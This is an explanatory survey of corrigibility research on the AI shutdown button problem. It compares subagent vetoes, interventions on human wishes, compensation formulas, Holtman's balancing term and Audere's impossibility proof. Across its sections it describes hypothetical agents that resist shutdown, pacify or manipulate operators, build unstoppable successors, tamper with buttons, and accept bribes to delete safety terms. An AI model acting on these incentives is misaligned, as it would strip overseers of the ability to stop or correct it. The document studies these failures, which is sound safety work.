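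Wentworth and Lorell replied that these figures come from conditioning. Whatever the plan, the U_N subagent averages over all three scenarios under do(no press) and expects 2, and the U_S subagent expects −2 under do(press), so neither gains anything from controlling the button. The commenter agreed that the calculation had used ordinary conditioning and could see no flaw in the version with interventions.

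Neither subagent protects the button, however. The U_N subagent doesn't try to remove it because it expects no press, and the U_S subagent wouldn't veto its removal because it expects a press whether or not the button is there. Wentworth and Lorell confirmed this when a commenter asked. So if the button contained enough wire for one more paperclip, the agent would probably take it apart. They also say that the design gives the agent no particular reason to care if its actions happen to kill the operators.

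Wentworth and Lorell are more confident about the signal that carries the button's state to the agent. A commenter worried that the subagents would tamper with this signal, or leave it out when they copied themselves. Wentworth and Lorell replied that both subagents want the signal to be accurate, since each expects an accurate reading to give it control.

Taylor pointed out in the comments that the agent would still bet as if the button were independent of anyone pressing it. Wentworth and Lorell replied that they expect corrigible agents to be inefficient in some ways, though they had no argument that this one was necessary. To fix it, they would first try adding a third subagent that uses the real probabilities and only tries to make money on the internal betting market. It would take the other side of any foolish bet and so correct the agent's odds.

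They could not say whether this would give the agent a reason to influence the button, but it probably would. The third subagent would have a bet on whether the button is pressed and, unlike the other two, would know what causes a press. It would earn money from any action that made its side of the bet more likely to win. To prevent this, the designers would have to keep it from influencing what the agent does.

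In another exchange, Wentworth and Lorell suggested that the two original subagents together should behave roughly like a single expected utility maximiser. The probability this maximiser assigns to a button press would mostly reflect each subagent's bargaining power rather than the evidence. Bargaining power would then play the role of q in Taylor's formula, which explains why the bad bets remain.

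The veto can also block worthwhile investments. One commenter considered an investment that loses 1 unit in the first step and gains 10 in every later step, while the default yields 0 throughout. If an early shutdown is unlikely, people will want the agent to invest. But the U_S subagent is certain that shutdown will come at the second step, so it compares −1 with 0 and vetoes the investment. Wentworth and Lorell replied that the two subagents have different utility functions, and an investment that loses 1 unit under U_N may lose nothing under U_S. The veto therefore isn't inevitable, but the design depends on a U_S that nobody has yet written down. They agreed with the commenter that each subagent's badly mistaken belief about the chance of shutdown is a drawback.

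The choice of default causes a related problem. If the default is to do nothing, the obvious safe choice, a U_S subagent that is already satisfied with it has no reason to agree to anything else. The 0.1 in the machinery example was meant to prevent this. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that U_S must somehow be able to do better than the default, or the agent will never act.

They would also like to give the U_N subagent most of the bargaining power, so that people can see what the system does with its normal goal. A commenter doubted that this is possible when both subagents have a full veto. Either one could threaten to veto everything unless it gets an equal share, and it has reason to do so if it expects the other to give in.

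A button that people can press at any time needs more subagents. Wentworth and Lorell propose one for each possible time of the first press, and one for the case where nobody presses it. Another commenter objected that extending the method to every possible instruction would require an enormous number of vetoes. If 1,000 subagents each had an independent 1% chance of vetoing a plan, only about one plan in 23,000 would pass. Someone else replied that subagents for neighbouring press times would be so similar that their vetoes would not be independent. That similarity helps with a shutdown button, but less with a range of unrelated instructions.

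Unlike causal indifference, the proposal doesn't require tuning k, but it keeps the other faults. The U_N subagent still plans for a world where people push the button and it doesn't respond, and the U_S subagent has no reason to veto the manipulation unless U_S penalizes manipulation. Neither subagent treats a person walking towards the button as evidence of a press or gains anything from an informed operator.

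### Intervening on the wish to press

Another proposal, posted on the LessWrong forum, moves the intervention from the button to the people who might press it. The agent maximises

E[U_N | do(nobody tries to press)] + E[U_S | do(somebody tries to press)].

Here U_S is 1 if the button goes down and the agent shuts down promptly, and 0 otherwise. The agent therefore gets nothing from the second term unless someone reaches the button and the button works. In Taylor's construction, do(press) moves the button directly, so it doesn't matter whether anyone can reach it.

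Suppose U_N is 10 and the agent could lock a cover over the button without lowering U_N. Without the cover, the two terms add up to 10 + 1 = 11. With it, the person who tries to press the button fails, and the total is 10. The agent therefore leaves the button accessible, whereas Taylor's agent would have been indifferent to the cover. This design gives the agent a reason to keep the button working, which neither causal indifference nor the two subagents provide.

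The design can also remove the incentive to prevent resistance, which came from imagined cases where people pushed a button that didn't respond. In the first term nobody wants to stop the agent, and in the second the agent does best if the button works. This depends on how much the intervention covers. If it only stopped people from trying to press the button, the agent would still have to plan for alarmed people who ignored the button and used bombs.

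The outcome of the 99% bet changes too. The proposal describes an agent that starts out treating the two cases as equally likely and watches people to find out which one it is in. People don't walk over to press the button unless they want to press it, so an approaching human is evidence that somebody wants the agent to stop. The agent then values the bet at −1 and declines. According to the proposal, it might even build a system to press the button at any clear hint that people want it pressed.

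This only works for signs that result from the wish. If the agent notices a fault in its work that will alarm people, it learns nothing about whether they will want to stop it, because the intervention cuts the wish off from its causes. In the staple game, the agent would still learn nothing from the coin if heads led to a press by making somebody want one.

The agent has a reason to monitor people closely, because their wishes are now valuable information. The author warns that this could become invasive. The agent still has no motive to keep people informed, since nothing it tells them can change the wish the intervention has fixed.

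A critic in the comments suggested that the agent would frighten people to find out sooner whether U_S or U_N counted. If they went for the button, it was U_S, and if they did nothing, it was U_N. The author replied that the intervention fixes what people want regardless of what the agent does, so frightening them reveals nothing. But the original post had described training in which people sometimes behaved normally before the intervention took effect, and the author admitted that the explanation contained a mistake.

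The critic showed why the timing matters. Suppose people start with a fixed wish that a later event may replace, and only the later wish determines which goal counts. If the chance that the event hasn't yet happened halves every year, the agent will resist shutdown in the first few days, because the wish that counts probably hasn't been set yet. After twenty years, it will treat what people want as almost conclusive. To avoid this, the author proposed contrasting people who never want to press with people who want to press at some point, but the critic found a flaw in that version too.

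The critic eventually restated the idea in a form they could not immediately break. In this version, the agent is certain that its behaviour has no effect on how much people want to shut it down at any time. It pursues U_S if that desire ever passes a fixed threshold, and U_N otherwise. The critic thought this had a good idea at its core, though it did little to make them expect a satisfying solution.

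The author and the critic disagreed about whether training could produce such an agent. The author planned to train it in a simulated world with one model of physics and another of people, swapping the model of people so that sometimes somebody wants to press the button and sometimes nobody does. The critic objected that an intelligent system would notice that human wishes were the only thing in its world that didn't respond to causes. Once deployed, it would see people react to what it did, and the training would no longer guarantee its behaviour. The author admitted to having underestimated this objection, but argued that a neural network would learn an exception for this one case. The author also hoped the damage would be limited, because an agent that shuts down soon after someone tries to stop it has little time to encounter unfamiliar situations.

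Two older problems also return. U_S here requires only that this agent shut down, so the agent can build a second agent that pursues U_N and has no button. The first agent can then have its own button pressed and collect the 1 unit while the second keeps pursuing U_N. The author calls this the main flaw and would address it with a measure of the agent's impact on the world. Carey and Everitt's version of U_S avoids the problem by counting subagents as part of the system that must shut down.

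Here too, the two goals need comparable scales. Under do(nobody tries to press), the button can still go down by accident. If that happens with probability 0.001 and U_N is 10, the agent expects to lose only 0.01, so it won't give up 1 unit of U_S to prevent the accident. If U_N is 10,000, it expects to lose 10, so it covers the button. A commenter raised a similar worry about false alarms, and the author agreed that the sizes of the two utilities would have to be balanced.

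The agent still accepts bad bets. It assumes that nothing it does can make people want to stop it, so someone can get it to bet that a reckless act won't get it shut down. The example given for this design was an offer of $100,000. Suppose the agent has no evidence yet about what people want, and the act will alarm them with probability 0.99. The agent gains 2 units if it goes ahead and nobody tries to stop it, and loses 1 if somebody does. It values the offer at +0.5, but the real value is again −0.97. This is more dangerous than the original example, in which the agent lost money by ignoring a person who was already on the way to the button, because here the agent also has to do something alarming to take the bet. One suggested repair was to combine the design with subagents, but the details had not been worked out.

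## Conditioning on the button and compensating the agent

A year before Taylor asked her question, Soares and colleagues worked out a design that achieves indifference without an intervention, using only ordinary conditional probabilities. It compensates the agent for a press, so that the agent expects to lose no utility if the button is pressed.

They adapted the method from Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), which studied agents that learn their values from people and so have a motive to manipulate what people teach them. The paper gave an example of an "indifferent" agent without that motive.

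### The compensation formula

In the three-step model, where the agent acts once before the button's state is known and once after, its utility U equals U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f if somebody does, where

f = E[U_N | no press] − E[U_S | press].

Both expectations take the agent's first action as given. The first term is a bonus that makes up for what the agent would have achieved under U_N without a press, so the agent has no reason to prevent a press. The second term subtracts what the agent expects to get under U_S, so the agent has no reason to cause a press.

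Let p be the probability of a press after some first action. The expected utility of that action is

E[U] = (1 − p) × E[U_N | no press] + p × (E[U_S | press] + f).

Substituting the definition of f cancels E[U_S | press], which leaves

E[U] = (1 − p) × E[U_N | no press] + p × E[U_N | no press] = E[U_N | no press].

The agent therefore chooses its first action to maximise the expected value of U_N given that nobody presses the button. Neither p nor U_S affects the choice.

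The programmers can calculate f even though its definition looks circular. The value of f depends on what the agent will do after a press, which depends on U, which contains f. But f is already a fixed number when the agent takes its second action, so it doesn't affect that choice. After a press the agent does whatever is best under U_S, so the programmers can work out that behaviour first and use it to calculate f.

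This solves the problem of choosing a payoff for shutting down. In the earlier example, leaving the button alone is now worth 10 and interfering is worth 9, whatever the payoff c. If the agent wins the lottery that raises its prospects to 50, the compensation rises too, and the two options are worth 50 and 49. But an agent that acts many times needs a separate bonus and penalty for every possible history. The compensation also covers only goal changes the designers have set the agent up to accept. *Double indifference is better indifference* points out that the agent will still resist any other change.

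### Managing the news

Conditioning on an unpressed button makes the agent care about what an unpressed button would reveal. Suppose a project is equally likely to succeed, yielding 10, or fail, yielding 0. If button presses are independent of the project's outcome, E[U_N | no press] is 5. If the agent builds a small arm that presses the button exactly when the project fails, an unpressed button means the project succeeded, so E[U_N | no press] is 10.

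The arm doesn't make the project more likely to succeed. Half the time the project fails and the arm shuts the agent down. The compensation then gives the agent 10, the value of the successful project it would have had if the button had stayed up. If building the arm lowers U_N by the same amount whether or not the project succeeds, the agent will build it as long as that amount is below 5.

Soares and colleagues introduced this example with a coin toss instead of the project. They compare the agent's reasoning to evidential decision theory, which recommends the action one would be most pleased to learn one had taken. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory as "an irrational policy of managing the news".

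Intervening on the button removes the incentive. Under do(no press), the button stays up whatever the arm does, so its position is not evidence about the project. The project still succeeds half the time, and the agent expects 5 with or without the arm.

| Arrangement | E[U_N given no press] | E[U_N under do(no press)] |
|---|---|---|
| Press unrelated to luck | 5 | 5 |
| Arm presses the button after bad luck | 10 | 5 |
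| Arm presses the button after good luck | 0 | 5 |

The last row shows the opposite incentive. If something already causes a button press after good luck, the compensated agent will give up as much as 5 in utility to remove that cause. For example, programmers who distrust U_N might reasonably shut the agent down when it gets a result with very high U_N, which would give the agent a reason to change their minds beforehand.

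The chance of success can be arbitrarily small. If the project succeeds once in a million runs, the agent still values the arrangement at 10, even though the arm will shut it down in the other 999,999. It may therefore take extreme gambles and arrange a press for every outcome except the best one. An agent that can't reach its own button could instead commit to provoking a press whenever it is unlucky.

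### Fixed weights and the asteroid

The fault doesn't depend on the compensation. Arbital describes a simpler design called naive utility mixing, which gives the two goals fixed weights however likely a press is. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the agent maximises

0.75 × E[U_N | no press] + 0.25 × E[U_S | press].

This design resembles causal indifference, but it conditions on the button instead of intervening on it. The agent can't change the weights, but it can change which events occur together with a press, so it may still have a reason to influence the button.

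Arbital's example is an asteroid that has a 99% chance of hitting Earth. Suppose U_N is 100 if the asteroid misses and 0 if it hits, and U_S is 10 for a clean shutdown in either case. If the button press is independent of the asteroid, the agent's score is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 3.25. If the agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it exactly when the asteroid hits, an unpressed button implies a miss, and the score rises to 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 10 = 77.5. The asteroid is still 99% likely to hit, but the agent acts as though its commitment had reduced that chance to 25%, the weight it gives to a press. Similarly, it would act as though committing to press the button if a lottery ticket lost would give the ticket a 75% chance of winning.

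An example of Taylor's shows that making the weights equal doesn't help either. A button switches an agent from making paperclips, which U_N counts, to making staples, which the second goal counts. The agent receives between 1 and 10 units of material, each amount equally likely, and can then press the button before turning every unit into one object. If its decision to press doesn't depend on the amount, it expects 5.5 objects under either goal, so its score is 5.5. If it presses the button only when it receives 10 units, it has 10 units when the button is pressed and an average of 5 when it isn't, so its score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5.

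The agent still makes only 5.5 objects on average, because it receives 10 units in one run in ten and an average of 5 in the other nine. The score is higher because the equal weights give the best case half of the total weight. If the design used interventions instead of conditioning, every way of using the button would score 5.5, because setting the button's position gives no information about how much material arrived.

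Arbital shows that correcting the weights to match the real probability of a press can leave the agent with no stable plan. Suppose the asteroid is 99% likely to hit, a strike is equally bad under both goals, and a press is initially 10% likely. Pressing the button exactly when the asteroid hits then seems to reduce the chance of a strike to 10%. But this plan makes a press 99% likely. With that weight, pressing exactly when the asteroid misses seems to reduce the chance of a strike to 1%. Switching to that plan makes a press only 1% likely, so the first plan looks better again.

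Another repair is to calculate compensation after the agent has learned how much material it received. If the agent in Taylor's example has received 3 units when it presses the button, its compensation is based on 3 paperclips, so it gains nothing by pressing the button when it has few units. Taylor replied with a case in which the agent avoids learning the amount by building a subagent and then going dormant. The subagent receives the material, presses the button if there are 5 units or fewer, and makes either one paperclip per unit or 42 staples, depending on which goal then applies. The dormant agent knows only that the button's position depends on the amount. An unpressed button implies an average of 8 units, so the compensated agent values this plan at 8, compared with 5.5 if the subagent leaves the button alone.

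The exchange that followed reintroduced the rare event. Suppose a press only starts the change of goal, and the change has a tiny chance of failing at random. The compensation after a press can then equal the average U_N over the cases where somebody pressed the button and the change failed. In Taylor's example, those cases contain 5 units or fewer, 3 on average, so the plan is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5 and the incentive disappears. But the agent now plans as if the change of goal will always fail, which is what it would have assumed under an intervention.

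### People who would resist

Conditioning does better on the second problem in Taylor's post *Two Problems with Causal-Counterfactual Utility Indifference*, which is that the agent has a motive to stop people from resisting after the button fails. When a button usually works, an unpressed button nearly always means that nobody wanted to press it, and people who didn't want to press it have no reason to resist.

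In the earlier example, where people push the button with probability 0.3, the agent expected 7 under do(no press), or 9 if it first persuaded people not to resist. Now suppose the agent conditions on no press instead, and the button fails once in a thousand pushes. The button stays up in 0.7 of runs because nobody pushes it, and in 0.0003 of runs because it fails. The agent therefore expects 10 × 0.7 / 0.7003, which is about 9.996. Persuasion would reduce this to 9, so the agent doesn't try it.

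The motive to prevent resistance returns if people are almost certain to push the button. Suppose they push with probability 0.99. The button then stays up in 1% of runs because nobody pushes it and in about 0.1% because it fails, so people will resist in roughly 9% of the cases where it stays up. The agent would now accept a loss of up to 0.9 to pacify them. Conditioning removes this motive only when failed presses are a small share of the cases where the button stays up.

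Compensation makes the bad bets worse. The agent acts as if the probability of a press were zero, so it will bet against a press at any odds.

### Broken buttons and unstoppable successors

The compensated agent places no value on the button as a means of shutting it down. Whether it maintains the button depends on what a press would be evidence of. If people would resist the agent when the button fails, a working button is useful to it, because the cases in which people want to stop it then no longer count. Without the button, its expected utility would be 7 instead of 9.996, so it would give up almost 3 units for a repair. If people tend to press the button after results that U_N rates highly, the agent would give up some utility to have the button removed. If a press has nothing to do with its prospects, the agent won't give up anything to fix a loose wire.

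The agent has even less reason to build successors that people can shut down. In the machinery example, suppose that leaving out the stop signal causes a disaster if the button is pressed, so that U_S is −1,000 instead of 0.

| | U_N without a press | U_S after a press | Compensation f | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a stop signal | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Without a stop signal | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

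The disaster lowers U_S by 1,000 and raises the compensation by the same amount, so the agent counts itself better off without the stop signal even when somebody presses the button and the machines keep running. Soares and colleagues prove that this holds however small the gain under U_N and however large the loss under U_S. The same reasoning applies when the agent rewrites its own code, so it won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to keep its shutdown routine.

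According to Arbital, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein found the same flaw in Armstrong's original proposal, and the flaw illustrates a general warning against putting a minus sign in front of a utility function. If the agent takes future changes in the compensation into account, anything that hurts its performance under U_S increases its compensation. If it doesn't, it will disapprove of its own future versions, which will use a different value for the compensation. Soares and colleagues say Armstrong's 2015 version avoids this failure but still makes the agent act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

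Soares and colleagues considered this fault harder to fix than managing the news. An agent that behaves exactly like a maximiser of U_N until somebody presses the button can't give up any U_N to stay stoppable.

### Holtman's balancing term

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, changed how the agent calculates its compensation and claimed to meet all five requirements of Soares and colleagues. In this design the agent collects a reward at every timestep, and later rewards count for less. When people press the button, the agent receives a single balancing payment of

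f = V_N(x) − V_S(x).

Here x is the complete state of the world when the button is pressed. V_N(x) is the total reward, measured by U_N, that an agent pursuing U_N from then on would expect to receive, and V_S(x) is the same quantity for U_S. After the press, the agent pursues U_S and expects V_S(x) from it. The compensating reward adds V_N(x) − V_S(x), so the agent's expected total is V_N(x), the same as if it had kept its old goal.

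The payment depends on what has already happened. If the project has failed when the arm presses the button, an agent pursuing U_N could get nothing more from it, so the payment keeps the agent's expected utility at 0. The agent therefore expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 with or without the arm. By contrast, conditioning on an unpressed button gave a failed project the value of a successful one.

Holtman tested the design in a simulated car factory. At each step, the agent can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. Petrol cars are worth 2 each until people press a button to stop their production, and −2 afterwards, while electric cars are always worth 1. Without lobbying, people press the button after six steps. The agent can also build nine petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without a balancing term, the agent lobbied for delay even when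 each attempt moved the press by only a tenth of a step. With the term, it built petrol cars for six steps, then switched to electric ones, and did not lobby even when one attempt could have moved the press by five steps.

Holtman also simulated the 2015 formula. The agent can predict the press with certainty, so "given no press" sometimes refers to an event with zero probability, which leaves the compensation undefined. When Holtman set undefined values to zero, the agent lobbied. In another simulation, the agent could build a free button-pressing arm and then gamble. If it won, it produced 20 cars. If it lost, it produced none and the arm pressed the button. Under the 2015 formula, the agent gambled even with a 30% chance of winning, while Holtman's agent refused any gamble with less than a 50% chance.

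Above 50%, Holtman's agent gambled and also built the arm, since the arm came with the gamble and required nothing extra. The balancing term makes the agent indifferent to a press, so any side benefit can lead it to cause one. In a separate test, the agent pressed or disabled the button whenever doing so raised that step's production by 1%, and avoided both when they lowered production by 1%. Holtman proposes making tampering difficult. For example, the agent could be designed to pursue U_N only while it receives a steady supply of signed messages from an operations centre, and to treat their absence as a press. To disable this button, it would have to steal or crack the signing key.

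### What the proofs cover

Holtman proves that the agent acts exactly as a maximiser of U_N would until the button is pressed, apart from an added safety penalty, and exactly as a maximiser of U_S would from then on. These results correspond to the fifth and first requirements, respectively. The second and third requirements, that the agent not prevent or cause a press, depend on tampering requiring substantial resources and on U_N itself giving the agent no reason to interfere with the button.

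A further proof concerns whether the agent preserves its shutdown goal, U_S. Holtman argues that Soares and colleagues found no incentive to preserve shutdown behaviour partly because their model puts the agent's goal outside the world, where nothing can alter it. Holtman's model stores the goal inside the world, so the agent can rewrite it. Suppose V_N(x) is 200 and V_S(x) is 100, and the agent considers replacing U_S with a goal that would lead it to collect only 40 by the original U_S. If it keeps U_S, its total after a press is 100 + 200 − 100 = 200. If it rewrites U_S, the total is 40 + 200 − 100 = 140. The subtracted 100 doesn't fall, because V_S(x) is calculated for an agent that still has the original goal. The agent therefore has a reason to keep U_S intact as long as a press has some chance of happening.

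It has no such reason to protect the equipment it will need after a press. If a machine breaks and V_S(x) falls from 100 to 40, an agent with the original goal also collects 40, so the total is still 40 + 200 − 40 = 200. In the factory, the agent wouldn't give up a single petrol car to save the equipment for making electric ones. Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for any step in which V_S(x) is below a fixed minimum. The agent then saved the equipment, and when it built a second petrol line run by a subagent, it chose a subagent that could be stopped.

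The penalty guarantees only a minimum, and only for what U_S measures. A subagent that makes engines instead of whole cars would avoid the penalty, because U_S in this example counts finished cars. For such cases, Holtman expects an advanced agent to prefer subagents it can stop and redirect, since its own plans may change. That seems plausible for many subagents, but it is an assumption, so the fourth requirement is only partly proved.

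The equivalence proofs rest on three conditions:

1. An agent with any of the goals involved always has a best action that leaves its goal unaltered.
2. A reward doesn't depend on which of these goals the agent holds.
3. The rest of the world behaves the same whichever of these goals is stored in the agent, except in response to what the agent does.

The first fails in what Holtman calls hostile universes. In one simulation, a visitor offers the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes its balancing term. The agent refused 4 cars but accepted 6, and then lobbied to delay the button press. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing its own goal, the agent held out until the offer was just over 5,000 cars. But such a large penalty makes the agent easy to blackmail, since it will give up a couple of cars to avoid even an implausible threat to its goal.

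Without the third condition, the agent can gain by lowering V_S(x), because that value is subtracted from its total after a press. It could build a device that inspects its memory and sabotages electric car production if the goal stored there is U_S alone. The real agent never triggers the device, because it stores the combined goal even after a press, but the hypothetical agent used to calculate V_S(x) does. If the sabotage reduces V_S(x) from 100 to 20, the real agent's total after a press rises from 200 to 100 + 200 − 20 = 280. In the simulations, the agent built the device and lobbied for an earlier press to collect the gain sooner.

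Holtman calls this virtual self-sabotage, and removes it by changing the calculation so that the imagined agents also have the combined goal in memory but act on U_N or U_S. The device can then no longer distinguish them from the real agent. The improved version needs only a form of the first condition.

The balancing term doesn't correct the agent's odds. The factory agent will interrupt production in the sixth step to upgrade its petrol line, although it knows people will press the button at the end of that step and it will never use the upgrade. Holtman accepts this as a drawback of the design. He also mentions his later work, in which an agent meets every requirement and still does some "lobbying for other reasons".

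The design also relies on a counterfactual. To calculate V_N(x), the agent imagines acting on its old goal after a press while the rest of the world stays as it is. This amounts to intervening on its goal instead of on the button. In that imagined future, people have pressed the button and can see that the agent is still pursuing its old goal. If they would then destroy it, the agent again seems to have a motive to prevent resistance.

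## What no indifferent agent can have at once

Agents that intervene on the button and agents that are compensated for a press reason differently, but both accept bad bets about the button. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* (Audere, LessWrong, May 2023) explains why this fault recurs by proving that no agent can both be indifferent to an event and bet sensibly on it in every situation, unless its preferences are circular.

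### The two conditions

The weak indifference condition requires an agent to prefer action A to action B if A has higher expected utility both given a press and given no press. Suppose A is worth 10 without a press and 3 with one, and a press has probability 0.3. B covers the button, which lowers both values by 1 and cuts the probability of a press to 0.01. An ordinary maximiser covers the button, because B's expected utility is 8.93 and A's is 7.9. The weak indifference condition requires A, because the agent should never give up utility to change the chance of a press.

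The sane pure bets condition requires the agent to prefer whichever of A and B has the higher expected utility when a press is equally likely under both. Audere calls such a choice a pure bet because it doesn't affect the probability of a press. If a press is 99% likely, for example, the condition rules out betting against it at close to even odds.

In most situations, the reasoning behind weak indifference is a mistake. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes a tax dodger who argues that, jailed or not, he will be better off if he hasn't paid. He ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thorstad uses the example against agents that ignore how long they will run, but it applies equally to weak indifference. In the shutdown case, though, designers want the agent to ignore how its actions affect the chance that the off button is pressed.

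### Northland and Southland

Audere's proof uses an example in which either Northland or Southland will win a war. The agent can send one letter, containing a bet on either country, to someone in either country. The courier wants peace and will probably persuade the king of whichever country he visits to surrender. Northland therefore has a 0.1 chance of winning if he visits Northland and a 0.9 chance if he visits Southland. A winning bet pays 1, and the courier charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits.

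In the table, the first letter of each action is the courier's destination and the second is the country the agent bets on.

| Action | Chance that Northland wins | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| NS | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| SS | 0.9 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| SN | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

The agent is supposed to be indifferent to who wins. The two conditions then force four preferences:

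1. NS over NN. The odds are the same and NS has the higher expected utility, so this is a sane pure bet.
2. SS over NS. SS pays 0.1 more whoever wins, so weak indifference requires it.
3. SN over SS, again as a sane pure bet.
4. NN over SN, again by weak indifference.

The fourth preference leads back to the start. Whichever action the agent picks, one of the conditions ranks another action above it.

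A commenter applied the story to shutdown. A Northland victory means nobody shuts the agent down, and sending the courier to Northland means acting in a way that alarms the people watching. Betting on Northland means investing in factories and laboratories that will be useful only if the agent keeps running, while betting on Southland means doing cautious work that people can interrupt at any time without loss.

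Audere shows that a similar problem exists for every utility function that distinguishes between at least two outcomes, so changing the agent's goal doesn't help. The proof only rules out a design that satisfies both conditions in all situations, so a particular agent may never meet such a problem.

A reader who accepts sane pure bets may still doubt the other condition, which Audere derives from a simpler one: if two actions have equal expected utility given a press, and equal expected utility given no press, the agent is indifferent between them. The second preference above follows if we add an action C with the payoffs of SS but the odds of NS. C is worth 0.9, so by sane pure bets the agent prefers it to NS. The agent is indifferent between C and SS because they have the same payoffs, so it must prefer SS to NS. A commenter asked how to construct C. C may not be among the agent's real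 options, so the argument needs an agent that also has preferences about hypothetical ones.

### The earlier designs in the table

Audere applies the proof only to the compensation formula of Soares and colleagues. The scores below come from putting the same payoffs into the other designs' formulas, treating a Northland victory as an unpressed button and assuming that winnings count equally under U_N and U_S.

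| Design | NN | NS | SS | SN | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maximiser | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | NS or SN |
| Causal indifference, q = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | NN or SS |
| Causal indifference, q = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | NN |
| Compensated agent | 1.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | NN |
| Holtman's balancing term | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | NS or SN |

With equal weights, causal indifference keeps weak indifference but gives up sane bets. It prefers NN to NS, although NN wins only one time in ten. No value of the weight q produces sensible bets in both Northland and Southland. NN scores q and NS scores 0.9 − q, so the agent bets sensibly in Northland only if q is below 0.45. SS scores 1 − q and SN scores q − 0.1, so it bets sensibly in Southland only if q is above 0.55.

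Olah and Taylor's channel rule, which sets the weight from the agent's own behaviour, does no better. Its solution is to choose NN half the time and SS half the time. This mixture's score under the rule is 0.5, but its actual value is 0.1.

The compensated agent considers only the payoff if there is no press, so it also chooses NN. It prefers SN to SS only because the odds there happen to favour Northland. Audere illustrates the fault with a bet in a sealed container that nobody opens for 364 days, so the bet can't affect the shutdown. The agent would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if there is no press and destroys a million if there is, however likely a press is.

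If doing nothing is worth 0, Wentworth and Lorell's two subagents would veto the two good bets, NS and SN, and leave the two bad ones. The subagent certain of no press expects −0.1 from NS, and the one certain of a press expects −0.1 from SN.

Holtman's agent is the exception, because it gives up weak indifference instead. After a press, its balancing term brings its total to what an agent with the old goal would expect, and that agent would have lost the bet too, so Holtman's agent weighs the bets by their real odds. But it also prefers NS to SS, so it accepts 0.1 less, whoever wins, to shift the odds. Holtman called this kind of behaviour "lobbying for other reasons". His factory agent still made a bad investment in petrol cars, because the investment's value depended on the agent continuing to build them after the press.

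Taylor had hoped for a design without a causal counterfactual. The proof doesn't depend on how an agent calculates, so removing the counterfactual can't by itself remove all bad bets, though it can remove some. Taylor's agent accepts one bet that loses whether or not the button is pressed. Both conditions require an agent to refuse that bet, so the agent accepts it because of the intervention.

Audere concludes that designers should choose in advance which condition to break and look for agents that break it in limited ways with a known bound on the loss. None of the designs in the table has such a bound built in.

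### When a press carries news

In the Northland problem, conditioning and intervention give the same answer. The agent's action and the winner together determine the payoff, so learning who won reveals nothing else that matters. The same proof would work if weak indifference were defined with "under do(press)" and "under do(no press)" instead of "given a press" and "given no press".

Elsewhere the two versions can differ, and the conditional one can then require something undesirable. Suppose a project is equally likely to have good luck, worth 10, or bad luck, worth 0, and a press doesn't change its value. Under a plain plan, people press the button in one run out of ten, always a run with bad luck. A second plan lowers the project's value by 1 and arranges a press in nine runs out of ten, and the one run without a press has good luck.

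| Plan | Expected value given no press | Expected value given a press | Expected value under either intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.56 | 0 | 5 |
| Costly rearrangement | 9 | 3.44 | 4 |

The second plan does better in both conditional columns, so the weak indifference condition as Audere states it requires the agent to choose it. But the plan only wastes 1 unit and makes a press far more likely. It scores higher by managing the news, since it changes which cases fall in each column without improving any of them. Causal indifference violates the stated condition by choosing the plain plan, which is clearly the better choice.

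One commenter doubted that the indifference conditions were desirable, since shutdown can be evidence of low utility. This example supports that doubt only for the conditional wording. The interventional wording avoids the problem, but the Northland proof still applies to it.

### Mixed actions, one-sided goals and altered values

The two best actions in the Northland problem tie at 0.8, and a commenter suggested tossing a coin between them. The toss is also worth 0.8 and gives each country an even chance of winning. The commenter acknowledged that if one action were slightly better, the agent would have to choose between maximising utility and keeping the odds even. The toss also doesn't remove the circle, which consists of preferences between pairs of single actions. An agent offered only NS and SS still has to rank them.

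The coin helps one kind of agent more than the commenter claimed. An agent that gives equal weights to the two conditional expectations scores NN at only 0.5 but the toss at 0.8, because a Northland victory is evidence that the coin chose SN. But if the coin lands on NS, the agent then scores NS at 0.4 and SS at 0.5, so it will want to change its choice and would need some way to bind itself to the result. A causally indifferent agent scores even the toss at 0.4, because intervening on the war provides no evidence about the coin.

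Another commenter suggested that the agent should care only about what happens while its "on switch" is on. Between actions that leave the switch equally likely to be on, it would take the one with the higher utility if the switch is on. If Northland stands for the switch, the agent chooses NN. Audere replied that the agent would also bet a million dollars against one cent that nobody will press the shutdown button. The commenter agreed, but didn't want an agent that plans for good outcomes for itself after a press. That worry is reasonable for an agent that might leave a successor running, but the million dollars belongs to people who will still want it after the agent stops. The proposal is also close to the compensated agent, which leaves out stop signals for the same reason.

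The commenter who had restated the story in terms of shutdown also attacked the sane pure bets condition, using the example of an AI that raises human intelligence with nanomedicine. The AI can run careful studies with people's cooperation, or release a virus that raises intelligence sooner and rewrites human values so that everybody loves the AI. Both plans leave almost no chance that the button will be pressed, and the virus scores higher under U_N, so the condition favours the virus.

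The commenter proposed intervening on the button with fixed weights, which is causal indifference again and doesn't solve this problem. Under do(no press), the virus still increases U_N and removes anyone who might resist the AI. Only a U_S that penalised the virus could count against it.

The example does show that two actions can leave a press equally likely for different reasons. *only a hack can solve the shutdown problem*, another LessWrong post, describes an agent that starts behaving dangerously and also breaks its operators' legs, so that the chance of a press stays the same. Audere could restrict the sane pure bets condition to actions that don't affect the causes of a press. The proof would still hold, because NN and NS send the same courier to the same king and differ only in the bet the courier carries.

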